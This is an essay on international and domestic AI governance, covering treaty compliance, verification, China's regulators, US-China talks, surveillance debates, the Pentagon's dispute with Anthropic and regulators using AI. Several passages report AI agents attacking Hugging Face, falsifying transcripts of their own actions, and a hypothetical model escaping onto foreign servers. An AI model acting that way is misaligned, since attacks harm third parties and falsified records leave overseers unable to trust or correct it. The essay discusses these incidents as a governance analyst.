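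Governments do not agree on which of these problems they face, partly because they disagree about how dangerous AI is to the country that builds it. A scientific panel could do the most good by helping to settle that disagreement. Xinhua's *UN scientific panel releases preliminary report on AI governance* (2026) reports that, when the panel's report came out, Bengio said science could not guarantee that more capable AI would be free of catastrophic harm. If leaders in Washington and Beijing came to believe that the harm would fall on them too, they would find rushing ahead less attractive, even without a penalty. But the same report might encourage them to race if they believed that careful engineering could protect the winner.

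## What must states be able to do at home for an international agreement to work?

A government can intend to keep a promise about AI and still break it, because private companies train most of the models. *On Compliance* (Chayes and Chayes, 1993) describes this problem in other fields. Any government can obey a ban on testing nuclear bombs in the atmosphere, because only governments test them. But a treaty to cut sulphur dioxide depends on what power stations and drivers do, so the state has to pass a law, write detailed rules and enforce them. Even rich Western countries could not be confident of succeeding. A limit on how much compute companies may use to train a frontier model would need similar laws, rules and enforcement.

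### Why do states break treaties?

The lawyers Abram Chayes and Antonia Handler Chayes thought that states seldom break treaties deliberately. More often, the wording is unclear, the state lacks the staff or money to comply, or the changes take longer than the treaty allows. Four years after governments signed the Montreal Protocol, only about half of its members had fully reported how much of the banned chemicals they used. Most of the others were developing countries that could not collect the figures without help. Chayes and Chayes therefore preferred assistance and clearer rules to sanctions, which are expensive and hard to organise.

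Downs, Rocke and Barsoom (1996), in *Is the Good News about Compliance Good News for Cooperation?*, replied that states comply with most treaties because most treaties require little of them. They compared judging treaties by compliance to judging school orchestras by counting wrong notes, since an orchestra that rehearses less can avoid mistakes by choosing easier music. They argued that "deep" treaties, which require states to act very differently than they otherwise would, need punishment for violations.

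Suppose a state gains *g* by cheating once, and its partner responds by suspending the treaty for *T* years, which costs the cheat *c* a year. If a state values next year's benefits at 95% of this year's, the threat works only if

g < c × (0.95 + 0.95² + … + 0.95ᵀ).

Even a permanent suspension is equivalent to losing only 19 years' worth of the treaty's benefits, so it cannot deter a state that expects to gain more than that by cheating. In Downs and colleagues' tariff example, suspending the deal for two periods was enough to support a 5% cut in tariffs, but even permanent suspension could not support a cut of more than about 37%. The threat of suspension might not deter a government that expects one secret training run to give it a decisive lead over its rivals.

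High compliance rates can't settle the dispute, because both sides predict them for treaties that are easy to keep. Breaches by states that could have complied are more informative. The great powers' 1920s Washington naval treaty limited the size of warships, but Japan and Italy each built a cruiser about 20% larger than they announced, even though both knew how to measure a ship's weight. European governments had clear rules and enough time under the 1999 Gothenburg Protocol on air pollution, yet some missed their targets, and governments with more political capacity did no better than the rest.

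The history of oil tanker rules gives some support to each side. From 1954 a treaty limited how much oil tankers could discharge at sea, but discharges were three to thirty times the limit or more. After 1978 the rules required tankers to have separate tanks for ballast water, and nearly all owners complied despite the cost. Downs and colleagues credit the penalty, since a port could detain a ship without the right certificate, which cost its operator about $20,000 a day. But inspectors could also check a tank in port much more easily than a discharge in mid-ocean.

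The best statistical evidence comes from *Obstinate and Inefficient* (Börzel, Hofmann and colleagues, 2010), which examined more than 6,300 violations of European law. Powerful member states broke the law most often, and small countries with efficient bureaucracies had the best record. Britain complied much better than Italy, which was similarly powerful but had a far less efficient bureaucracy. Capacity and willingness both mattered, at least in a union with its own court. For an agreement on AI, the United States and China look more like the powerful states in this study than like the countries that could not count their chemicals. Technical help would do little to make either of them comply, though it could matter a great deal for smaller members.

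### The national offices behind a treaty

International inspectors depend on national officials. Under the IAEA's safeguards, each state without nuclear weapons must run a system that accounts for its nuclear material, and the agency checks those accounts. In 2020 the agency started a programme to help countries whose systems were weak.

The Paris Agreement also relies on countries' own accounts of their emissions. Statisticians estimate emissions by multiplying the amount of an activity, such as tonnes of coal burned, by the emissions from each unit of it. An error in the coal figure therefore carries over into the emissions total. In 2015 China revised its energy statistics and revealed that it had been burning up to 17% more coal a year than previously reported. An error that large can occur without anyone lying, because thousands of small mines and factories are hard to count.

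UN Security Council Resolution 1540, adopted in 2004 after the exposure of A. Q. Khan's nuclear smuggling network, applies to every state, whichever treaties it has joined. Governments must make it illegal for terrorists and other private groups to acquire nuclear, chemical or biological weapons. They must also guard dangerous materials, police their borders and control exports. A committee reviews what governments report, but it has no inspectors. A country can therefore pass an export law and report it even if none of its customs officers would recognise a centrifuge part. Capable states have also failed to control exports. Iraq's secret nuclear programme bought from suppliers in the United States and West Germany, where, Chayes and Chayes noted, the will and ability to control such exports were presumably highest.

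Self-reporting has caused similar trouble in public health. According to *Adoption of pandemic treaty is historic*, experts routinely question the annual reports in which states assess their own readiness for epidemics, because states can manipulate them. Outside evaluations exist but are voluntary.

### Chemical and biological weapons

The Chemical Weapons Convention, in force since 1997, combines national offices with international inspectors. Each member must pass criminal laws to enforce it and set up a national authority, which gathers declarations from chemical companies and deals with the inspectors. Inspectors from the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons, in The Hague, watched members destroy about 72,000 tonnes of declared weapons. The United States was the last to finish, in 2023. The system is weaker against undeclared weapons. Syria joined in 2013 and gave up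 1,300 tonnes of chemicals, but investigators later concluded that its air force had dropped sarin in 2017. Members can demand a short-notice inspection of any suspicious site, but none did so in the convention's first 25 years.

The Biological Weapons Convention, in force since 1975, also requires national laws but has no body to verify compliance. The Soviet Union, one of its three founding sponsors, secretly expanded its weapons programme after signing. The programme employed tens of thousands of people, many of them in Biopreparat, a network of institutes that posed as civilian. In 1979 anthrax escaped from a military plant in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. Soviet officials blamed the deaths on contaminated meat. Western governments learned how large the programme was mainly from scientists who defected from 1989 onwards. President Boris Yeltsin admitted the deception in 1992.

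Neither unclear wording nor a shortage of scientists can explain this breach. The Soviet state's capacity made a bigger violation possible.

Negotiators spent six years on a protocol to the Biological Weapons Convention that would have added declarations, visits to laboratories and investigations. In July 2001 the United States rejected the draft, arguing that it would not catch cheats and would expose the secrets of drug companies and biodefence laboratories. The objection had some force, because a vaccine plant and a weapons plant can use the same equipment, and a few cells can regrow a destroyed stock. Supporters thought that visits would still have made a programme as large as the Soviet Union's Biopreparat harder to hide. The talks collapsed, and a quarter of a century after they began, the convention still had no inspectors.

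AI has something in common with both cases. Training a frontier model, like making chemical weapons in quantity, takes a large site full of expensive equipment. The finished model is more like a germ, because anyone who has one copy can make more.

### What a limit on training would require

Suppose two countries agree that no company may use more than 10²⁶ operations to train a model unless both governments approve. If each chip performs 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second, a cluster of 100,000 chips would reach the limit in about 29 days, and a cluster of 10,000 would reach it in about 290 days. A government that asked companies for a declaration only once a year could miss the 29-day run, so it would need more up-to-date information to enforce the limit.

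| | What the state must know and control | Who can do it now |
|---|---|---|
| Data centres | Location, owner and power use of large sites; a right to enter | The EU collects energy data from sites above 500 kW, but not chip counts. The United States has no federal register. |
| Chips | Who holds them, including after resale | The United States controls exports but loses track of many chips. China's official records are unlikely to include smuggled ones. |
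| Developers | Plans for a large run before it starts; a power to stop it | Companies must notify the EU within two weeks of learning that a model will pass 10²⁵ operations. China registers public services, not training runs. |
| Incidents | Escapes, thefts and serious misuse, with the logs | The EU, some American states and China require reports, each with different definitions. |

No government has all of this. The United States came closer under President Biden's 2023 order, since revoked, which required companies to report large training runs and computing clusters. The US government can stop a company quickly, as it did with Anthropic in June 2026, but it has no routine way to find out about a training run.

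A government must also be able to convince the other side that it is complying. In the 1980s the Reagan administration wanted to develop space-based missile defences without violating a treaty that restricted testing them. According to Chayes and Chayes, a legal unit in the Defense Department conscientiously checked every planned test against a set of internal rules. The rules were secret and often depended on design features that outsiders could not see, so the Soviet Union had no way to confirm the results. Beijing would likewise be unable to confirm the findings of an American office that certified training runs from confidential company logs. The tanker rules suggest a partial remedy, which is to regulate equipment that a visitor can check, such as the number of chips in a building and how they are connected.

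### China's regulators

China already requires companies to register many AI services before the public can use them. The main regulator is the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), which is also an office of the Communist Party. Under rules in force since August 2023, a company whose chatbot could influence public opinion must assess the chatbot's security and file the results. The CAC had registered 346 generative AI services by the end of March 2025.

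The 2024 version of the technical standard behind these filings asks companies to prepare at least 2,000 test questions covering 31 risks, plus at least 500 questions the model should refuse. The model has to refuse 95% of that second set. Most of the risks concern content, starting with threats to "core socialist values", but the list also includes discrimination, privacy and commercial misconduct. A company could pass without showing whether its model can hack a bank or help someone make a pathogen. The rules also exempt research and development that does not provide services to the Chinese public, so a training run needs no approval under them.

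China has more relevant expertise outside the regulator. Shanghai AI Laboratory, a state-backed institute, published tests of models' cyber, biological and self-replication risks in July 2025. Several research bodies formed the China AI Safety and Development Association in February 2025 to represent the country in talks with foreign testing institutes, but the association has no regulatory powers.

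The CAC can enforce rules against large companies. In July 2021, days after the ride-hailing company Didi sold shares in New York against officials' wishes, the agency had its app removed from Chinese app stores. A year later it fined Didi about $1.2 billion. The agency also reported acting against more than 3,500 products in the first stage of a 2025 campaign against misuse of AI, though Chinese courts and newspapers rarely check its figures. These cases show what the CAC can do when the party leadership wants action, but they are little evidence of whether it could stop a training run that the same leadership, or the army, wanted to finish.

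### What the United States and China put in writing

At their Beijing summit in May 2026, Trump and Xi agreed that their governments would hold a dialogue on AI (Zhu 2026, *Sino-US cooperation on AI on the table*). The two countries had held one round of AI talks in 2024, under Biden. The National Security Council and the State Department led that round for the United States, while China brought in its science and internet regulators (Geopolitechs, *China Announces New U.S.-China AI Dialogue After Trump Visit*). This time Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent was to lead for the United States, according to two people briefed on the plan (Chen 2026, *US, China gear up for mid-September AI safety dialogue*). An analysis from Fudan University welcomed the use of trade negotiators because they meet often, and expected the talks to lean towards export controls. Trade officials can strike bargains,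 but they would need specialists from other agencies to judge a claim about an AI model.

The September meeting took place shortly before Xi's state visit to Washington. Both governments then published nearly identical sentences, which ChinaTechNews.com's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes. The governments set up a dialogue "to exchange views on risks and benefits", promised another exchange in or by November, and agreed to create a channel for incidents. The White House used the term "super intelligence", Trump's preferred name for AI, while Beijing used "AI". Neither government's text defines an incident or requires either side to report one.

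After Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen in November, Bessent told CNBC they had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). Neither side has explained how this would work, according to Udinmwen's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (2026). In November 2024, Biden and Xi had made a narrower promise that humans should control any decision to use nuclear weapons, and both governments included it in their written accounts.

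Chayes and Chayes would expect wording this loose to cause trouble. If an American model escaped into a Chinese company's servers, officials in Washington could reasonably disagree about whether they had to notify Beijing. They might also know too little to help, because developers can miss such incidents themselves. OpenAI reportedly learned of its own models' attack on Hugging Face from Hugging Face's announcement.

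### The network of testing institutes

Ten members, including the United States, Britain, the EU, Japan and Kenya, launched a network of AI safety institutes in November 2024. Since December 2025 it has been called the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. Its members have run joint tests, including a 2025 exercise on AI agents in several languages, partly to learn why two laboratories can get different results from the same model. Any agreement that relied on test results would need this kind of joint testing, since a government accused of hiding a dangerous model could otherwise blame the other side's testing method.

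China was not a founding member of the network, which cannot compel companies or governments to act. Its members also have unequal powers, since the EU can act on its test results while UK AISI can only advise.

### Should governments wait for a crisis?

Chatham House, the London foreign policy institute, argues that a serious system of international governance may emerge only after a crisis, when doing nothing is clearly worse than cooperating. It thinks the United States is unwilling to bind its companies by treaty when it could regulate them at home, and that China cannot accept giving outsiders access to confidential model weights and training. Regulators also lack the computers, experts and legal powers to check what companies tell them. Chatham House notes that Britain's first £100 million for its AI Safety Institute, meant to last two years, is less than a major AI company spends in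 a week.

The 2026 talks are some evidence against a complete deadlock, but they do not yet test the argument, because the two governments have agreed only to exchange views. Events since July fit the argument fairly well. The Hugging Face attack and the other incidents that summer came before the September agreement on a channel, though the leaders had already agreed to talk in May.

Even if Chatham House is right about timing, governments have reason to prepare now. The Chernobyl reactor exploded in April 1986, and the Soviet Union said nothing publicly until Swedish monitors detected the fallout two days later. By the end of September, governments had adopted two conventions, one on reporting nuclear accidents and one on helping after them. The accident created the political support for the conventions, but governments could move that fast partly because the IAEA already existed and experts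 had largely worked out the texts in guidelines it published in 1984 and 1985, after Three Mile Island.

Negotiators of an AI agreement would have less to start from. They would need a shared definition of an incident and officials in each country with a right to see company logs. Recruiting and training those officials takes years. If someone had already copied the model involved in a crisis, an agreement reached five months later would be too late to contain it.

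The main objection to preparing early is that a state may pay for offices that no treaty ever uses. But a register of large data centres would also help a government enforce its own laws and find smuggled chips. Schwab and colleagues argue that countries can close many of these gaps before they agree on which AI capabilities to prohibit. Secrecy is a harder objection, because a complete list of a country's largest computing sites would be valuable to a foreign spy or an enemy's air force. Governments could keep the full list at home and prepare a less detailed version to exchange.

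## Can a state be strong enough to govern AI without abusing that strength?

A government that can read a developer's logs, enter its data centres and stop its training runs could use the same powers to punish a critic or help a friend. Researchers disagree about whether to worry more about a weak state or a strong one.

### The case for much stronger states

In *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), the philosopher Nick Bostrom compares invention to drawing balls from an urn. Most balls drawn so far have been white (beneficial) or grey (mixed). A black ball would be a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it. Bostrom thinks individuals would have destroyed many cities if an atomic bomb had required only glass, metal and a battery, instead of plutonium or highly enriched uranium.

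Bostrom's hypothesis is that continued technological progress will at some point make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely unless the world changes in certain ways. By devastation he means an event at least as bad as the death of 15% of the world's people, or a fall in world output of more than half that lasts over a decade. At present, states cannot reliably stop individuals from committing serious crimes, and nothing reliably makes states cooperate when their vital interests are at stake. A few people would also cause mass destruction even if doing so greatly harmed them.

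Bostrom finds it plausible that more than one person in a million would attempt mass destruction whatever the penalty. That is at least 8,000 people in a world of eight billion, and if the police stopped 99.9% of them, at least eight would still succeed. He therefore imagines a "High-tech Panopticon", in which everyone wears a tag with cameras and microphones, AI software analyzes the recordings, and officers step in when it flags something. He estimates that this would cost $140 per person a year, less than 1% of world output.

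Bostrom does not recommend building a surveillance system to prevent such disasters. He considers the vulnerable world hypothesis an open question, and warns that even an unused system would risk "turnkey totalitarianism". But he notes that the system would take years to build, while the warning before a disaster might last only days. The economist Robin Hanson (2018), in *Vulnerable world hypothesis*, was sceptical that technology is making the world more vulnerable in the way Bostrom describes, and warned against relying too much on governance.

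The argument for watching everyone applies only to technologies that almost anyone can use to cause mass destruction. Training a frontier model still requires a large data centre, so a government can watch a few companies instead. It loses that option once someone publishes the weights of a dangerous model. Firm control of a few developers could therefore make mass surveillance less tempting later.

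### The narrow corridor

In *The Narrow Corridor* (2019), the economists Daron Acemoglu and James Robinson argue that liberty survives where state and society are both strong and keep each other in check. Borrowing Thomas Hobbes's name for the state, they call a state that dominates society a "despotic Leviathan" and one that can barely function an "absent Leviathan".

Acemoglu and Robinson (2023), in *Weak, Despotic, or Inclusive?*, model the development of the state as a contest between elites and citizens. Elites build state capacity, which is productive but also helps them control society. Citizens can respond by building their own ability to organise. The state becomes weak if society starts out much stronger, and despotic if the elite does. If they are evenly matched, the state becomes inclusive and eventually develops the most capacity of the three. In this model, resistance from society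 makes the state more capable in the long run. Mann's comparison of Britain with the wartime dictatorships suggested the same.

The theory is hard to test because nobody has a good measure of the two kinds of power. *Mapping the Narrow Corridor with Large Language Models* (Songhori, 2026) used four AI models to score twelve countries decade by decade. Most countries ended up where the book would place them, but the models' training data probably included the same histories, and perhaps the book itself. Changes in the models' scores for state power barely correlated with changes in an expert index, partly because the index measured only control of territory. The corridor is a plausible reading of history, but legislatures can't use it to determine how much power is too much.

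Bullock, Hammond and Krier (2025), in *AGI, Governments, and Free Societies*, warn that AI with the abilities of human experts could push a country out of the corridor on either side. A government could use it to monitor people in far more detail and to automate decisions that officials now make. Software may carry out an unjust order that an official could refuse. Alternatively, private groups with thousands of AI agents could outperform public institutions until the state lost its authority. Simply strengthening or weakening the state would reduce one danger and increase the other.

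### What market-minded critics fear

Adam Thierer, a libertarian writer, favours "permissionless innovation", in which companies can launch AI products without asking first and the government mainly enforces existing law. Winter and Bullock (2026), in *Radical Optionality*, who disagree with him, still concede that governments have often regulated new technologies badly. (This is Charlie Bullock of LawAI, not Justin Bullock, who wrote with Hammond and Krier.)

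One of the critics' main worries is that early rules lock in mistakes. Congress passed a law on home audio taping in 1992, and personal computers soon made most of it obsolete. California's vetoed SB 1047 would have covered only models that cost more than $100 million to train. Months later the Chinese company DeepSeek produced a leading model after apparently spending less than $6 million on the final training run of its base model, not counting earlier experiments. A fixed threshold can thus become outdated quickly. SB 1047's threshold would have been too lenient in this case, so the example supports letting officials update thresholds at least as much as it supports having no rule.

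Critics also fear that regulation protects large companies, as Stigler predicted. If a rule cost every developer $5 million a year, a start-up with $20 million in revenue would lose 25% of it, while Anthropic, at its third-quarter revenue rate, would lose less than 0.01%. The House draft's audit requirement avoids most of this problem by exempting smaller developers.

Excessive caution does real harm, but the harm is hard to count and the people harmed are hard to identify, as with delayed medicines. Winter and Bullock say that air pollution has probably killed hundreds of thousands of people whom cheaper nuclear power could have saved, and they blame regulatory barriers. The history of cancelled American reactors suggests that regulators were only partly responsible.

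Winter and Bullock reply that hardly anyone would let private buyers acquire nuclear weapons. If AI becomes similarly important to the military, governments will eventually regulate it, and those that have not prepared may do so harshly and badly.

### Preparing without restricting

As an alternative, Winter and Bullock propose "radical optionality", in which governments would hold back from heavy restrictions for now but start gathering information and hiring experts. Governments would also require companies to report on their most advanced models, protect whistleblowers, test models and help companies guard their model weights against theft. Winter and Bullock think this would burden companies very little. A reporting rule proposed by the Biden administration would have required about five companies to send one email every few months.

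They would let governments spend almost without limit on this preparation. They argue that a measure with only a 5% chance of improving the outcome of a change as large as the Industrial Revolution would justify its cost. This reasoning could justify almost any programme, so it gives a finance ministry little help in choosing between programmes.

A government with more power may look for reasons to use it. Winter and Bullock accept this risk and rely on elected politicians to oversee the agencies. They deliberately leave out broader emergency powers, which a president could turn against opponents. Most of what they propose would be hard to abuse, because being good at testing models gives an agency little power over citizens.

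The difficult part is deciding when to stop waiting, since clear evidence of harm may come too late (Collingridge's dilemma). Winter and Bullock mention rules that take effect when a specified condition is met, which would help if legislators could agree on the condition in advance. Otherwise officials may improvise, as they did with export controls in June 2026.

### The Pentagon's case against Anthropic

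Anthropic signed a $200 million contract with the Pentagon in July 2025, but the two then disagreed about how the military could use Claude, Anthropic's model. Press Rundown's *U.S. appeals court upholds Pentagon’s supply chain risk designation of Anthropic* (2026) reports that Anthropic wanted assurances that the military would not use Claude for fully autonomous weapons or domestic mass surveillance. The Pentagon wanted to use it for all lawful purposes. After talks failed, the Pentagon labelled Anthropic a supply-chain risk, which restricts the military's use of Claude and contractors' use of it in Pentagon work.

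The Pentagon relied on two legal designations, so Anthropic challenged them in two courts. In August a federal judge in San Francisco found one unlawful. On 25 September the federal appeals court in Washington voted two to one to uphold the other. Judge Gregory Katsas, joined by Judge Neomi Rao, found that the Pentagon had enough grounds to treat the continued use of Claude in its systems as a security risk covered by the law. Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented. The two rulings do not strictly contradict each other because they concern different laws.

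The government argues on security grounds that the military need not rely on a supplier whose restrictions could interfere with essential operations, according to the summary in *Appeals Court Rules that Pentagon Can Label Anthropic a 'Supply Chain Risk'* (Eastman, 2026). This is a reasonable concern. It would be dangerous for a commander to discover during a battle that the software won't carry out an order, and a company's update could change how the model behaves after the military has tested it.

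But the Pentagon could have dealt with much of this by ending the contract. The label also limits what contractors can choose. Winter and Bullock wrote in April that the government appeared to be punishing a lawful negotiating position by abusing powers meant for foreign adversaries and wartime emergencies. They also admitted that in a real emergency the government might need to remove an AI company from military supply chains just as quickly.

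On 13 October Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case. It argued that the ruling gives the defence secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors, even without "any evidence of hostility or bad motive", according to the petition as quoted in Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026). It also argued that he skipped the notice and chance to respond that Congress required. The panel had accepted that he could act immediately on urgent national security grounds. On 20 November Morse wrote in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* (2026) that the full court would probably agree to rehear the case, because since 2018 it had reversed rulings in favour of the executive in three major cases. The court had not yet announced a decision.

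The courts have limited the government somewhat. It had to defend its reasons before judges, and one judge ruled against it on a question of national security. But the dispute was already under way in April, and Anthropic still carried the label in November. A company with less money might have given in. Overlapping powers also help the government. If two designations each had an independent 50% chance of surviving in court, there would be a 75% chance that at least one survived.

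The Anthropic case supports the critics' distrust of officials, but not the idea that a weak AI regulator keeps companies safe from the state. The Pentagon used supply-chain law against the company and the Commerce Department used export law in June, and neither needed an AI regulator to do so.

### Regulators that use AI

AI could also make a small regulator much more capable. Suppose a company hands over 10,000 log entries, ten of which record serious incidents. An AI system that catches nine of the ten and wrongly flags 1% of the rest would leave officials with about 109 entries to read. They would miss one incident, but without the system a team of 36 people might never read most of the logs. The same software could compare a company's safety framework with its test results, or try thousands of ways around a model's safeguards.

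Better detection helps little if officials don't act on it. Bullock and colleagues describe a tax department whose software correctly identified fraudulent firms. Inspectors confirmed that the firms did not exist, but the department had no clear process for following up, so its response was slow and inconsistent. In the earlier five-step example, suppose AI raised the chance of noticing a breach and the chance of understanding it from 80% to 95% each. All five steps would then succeed 46% of the time instead of 33%. If officials were willing to act in only 20% of cases, the same improvement would raise the overall success rate from 8% to 12%.

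An agency might also let AI make some decisions. Caputo (2025), in *(When) Should We Delegate AI Governance to AIs?*, finds a precedent in administrative law, the rules that govern public agencies. Legislatures already delegate to agencies that know more than legislators do but may drift from their purpose. Courts expect an agency to follow a clear principle set by Congress, consider the whole record, and give its true reasons rather than ones it invents later. Agencies must also usually let the public comment on new rules. Caputo suggests that an AI system could propose the threshold at which a model needs a full evaluation, while an accountable person makes the final decision. People might keep other decisions entirely to themselves, such as those about the military's use of autonomous AI.

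Giving true reasons is the hardest requirement for AI to meet, because a model can produce a convincing explanation that does not match how it reached its answer. Caputo hopes that research into models' inner workings will eventually reveal more about their reasons than courts can learn about an official's. For now, there is reason for caution, since some agents in the Hugging Face attack falsified transcripts of their own actions.

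*Cognitive Comparability and the Limits of Governance* (Rost, 2026) raises a deeper objection. Courts, legislatures and the public can normally check an agency independently of one another, but if none of them can understand its decisions, all these checks weaken together. The paper concerns a hypothetical superintelligent authority, but a milder version of the problem could occur if an office's staff, its managers and the judges reviewing its decisions all rely on the same AI summary.

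Regulators that use AI would also depend on the companies they regulate, since these companies build the most capable models. If an agency used Claude to examine Anthropic, Anthropic could change or withdraw the model, and competitors' confidential evidence might pass through Anthropic's servers. The Pentagon's worry about suppliers applies here too. An agency could reduce the risk by giving models from two rival companies the same files, with some known violations planted in them, and checking whether each model finds the violations. It could also run an openly published model on its own computers, though that model might be less capable and the agency would need more compute.

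### Limits on power and what they cost

Most of the dangers of a strong regulator have familiar remedies, but each remedy makes the regulator slower or forces it to share secrets.

| Limit | What it helps prevent | What it costs |
|---|---|---|
| Criteria written in a statute | Punishing a company for its opinions | Officials may lack power over a danger nobody foresaw |
| Published reasons | Excuses invented later; unequal treatment of rivals | Time to write them; details that could help attackers |
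| Appeal to a court | Mistakes that nobody corrects | Weeks or months, if the order has to wait for the result |
| Expiry dates | Emergency measures that become permanent | Repeated reviews; a company may simply wait |
| Independent inspectors | Officials who distort the evidence | Time to check; more people who know the secrets |

Inspectors who answer to the White House, as CAISSI's officials increasingly seem to, would not meet the last condition.

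Bostrom suggests designing surveillance systems so that several independent parties must agree before anyone can use them. The same idea could apply to orders to withdraw a model. Suppose three independent bodies would each wrongly approve 20% of abusive orders and wrongly reject 10% of justified ones. Requiring all three to agree would let through fewer than 1% of abusive orders but block 27% of justified ones. Requiring only two to agree would let through about 10% of abusive orders and block about 3% of justified ones.

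These figures hold only if the three bodies make mistakes independently. If all of them relied on one technical report, they would tend to make the same mistake, and three votes would offer little more protection than one. At least one body would need its own access to the model and its own experts.

A law could use both voting rules at different times. Two votes might be enough to suspend a model for 14 days, as long as the public got a short explanation and the company got a hearing within that period. Extending the order would take all three votes, and the company could appeal to a court. A mistaken suspension could still cost a company two weeks of sales, so the law might also require the government to compensate it if the order proved unjustified. That requirement could make officials hesitate in a real emergency, especially if the money came from their own agency's budget.
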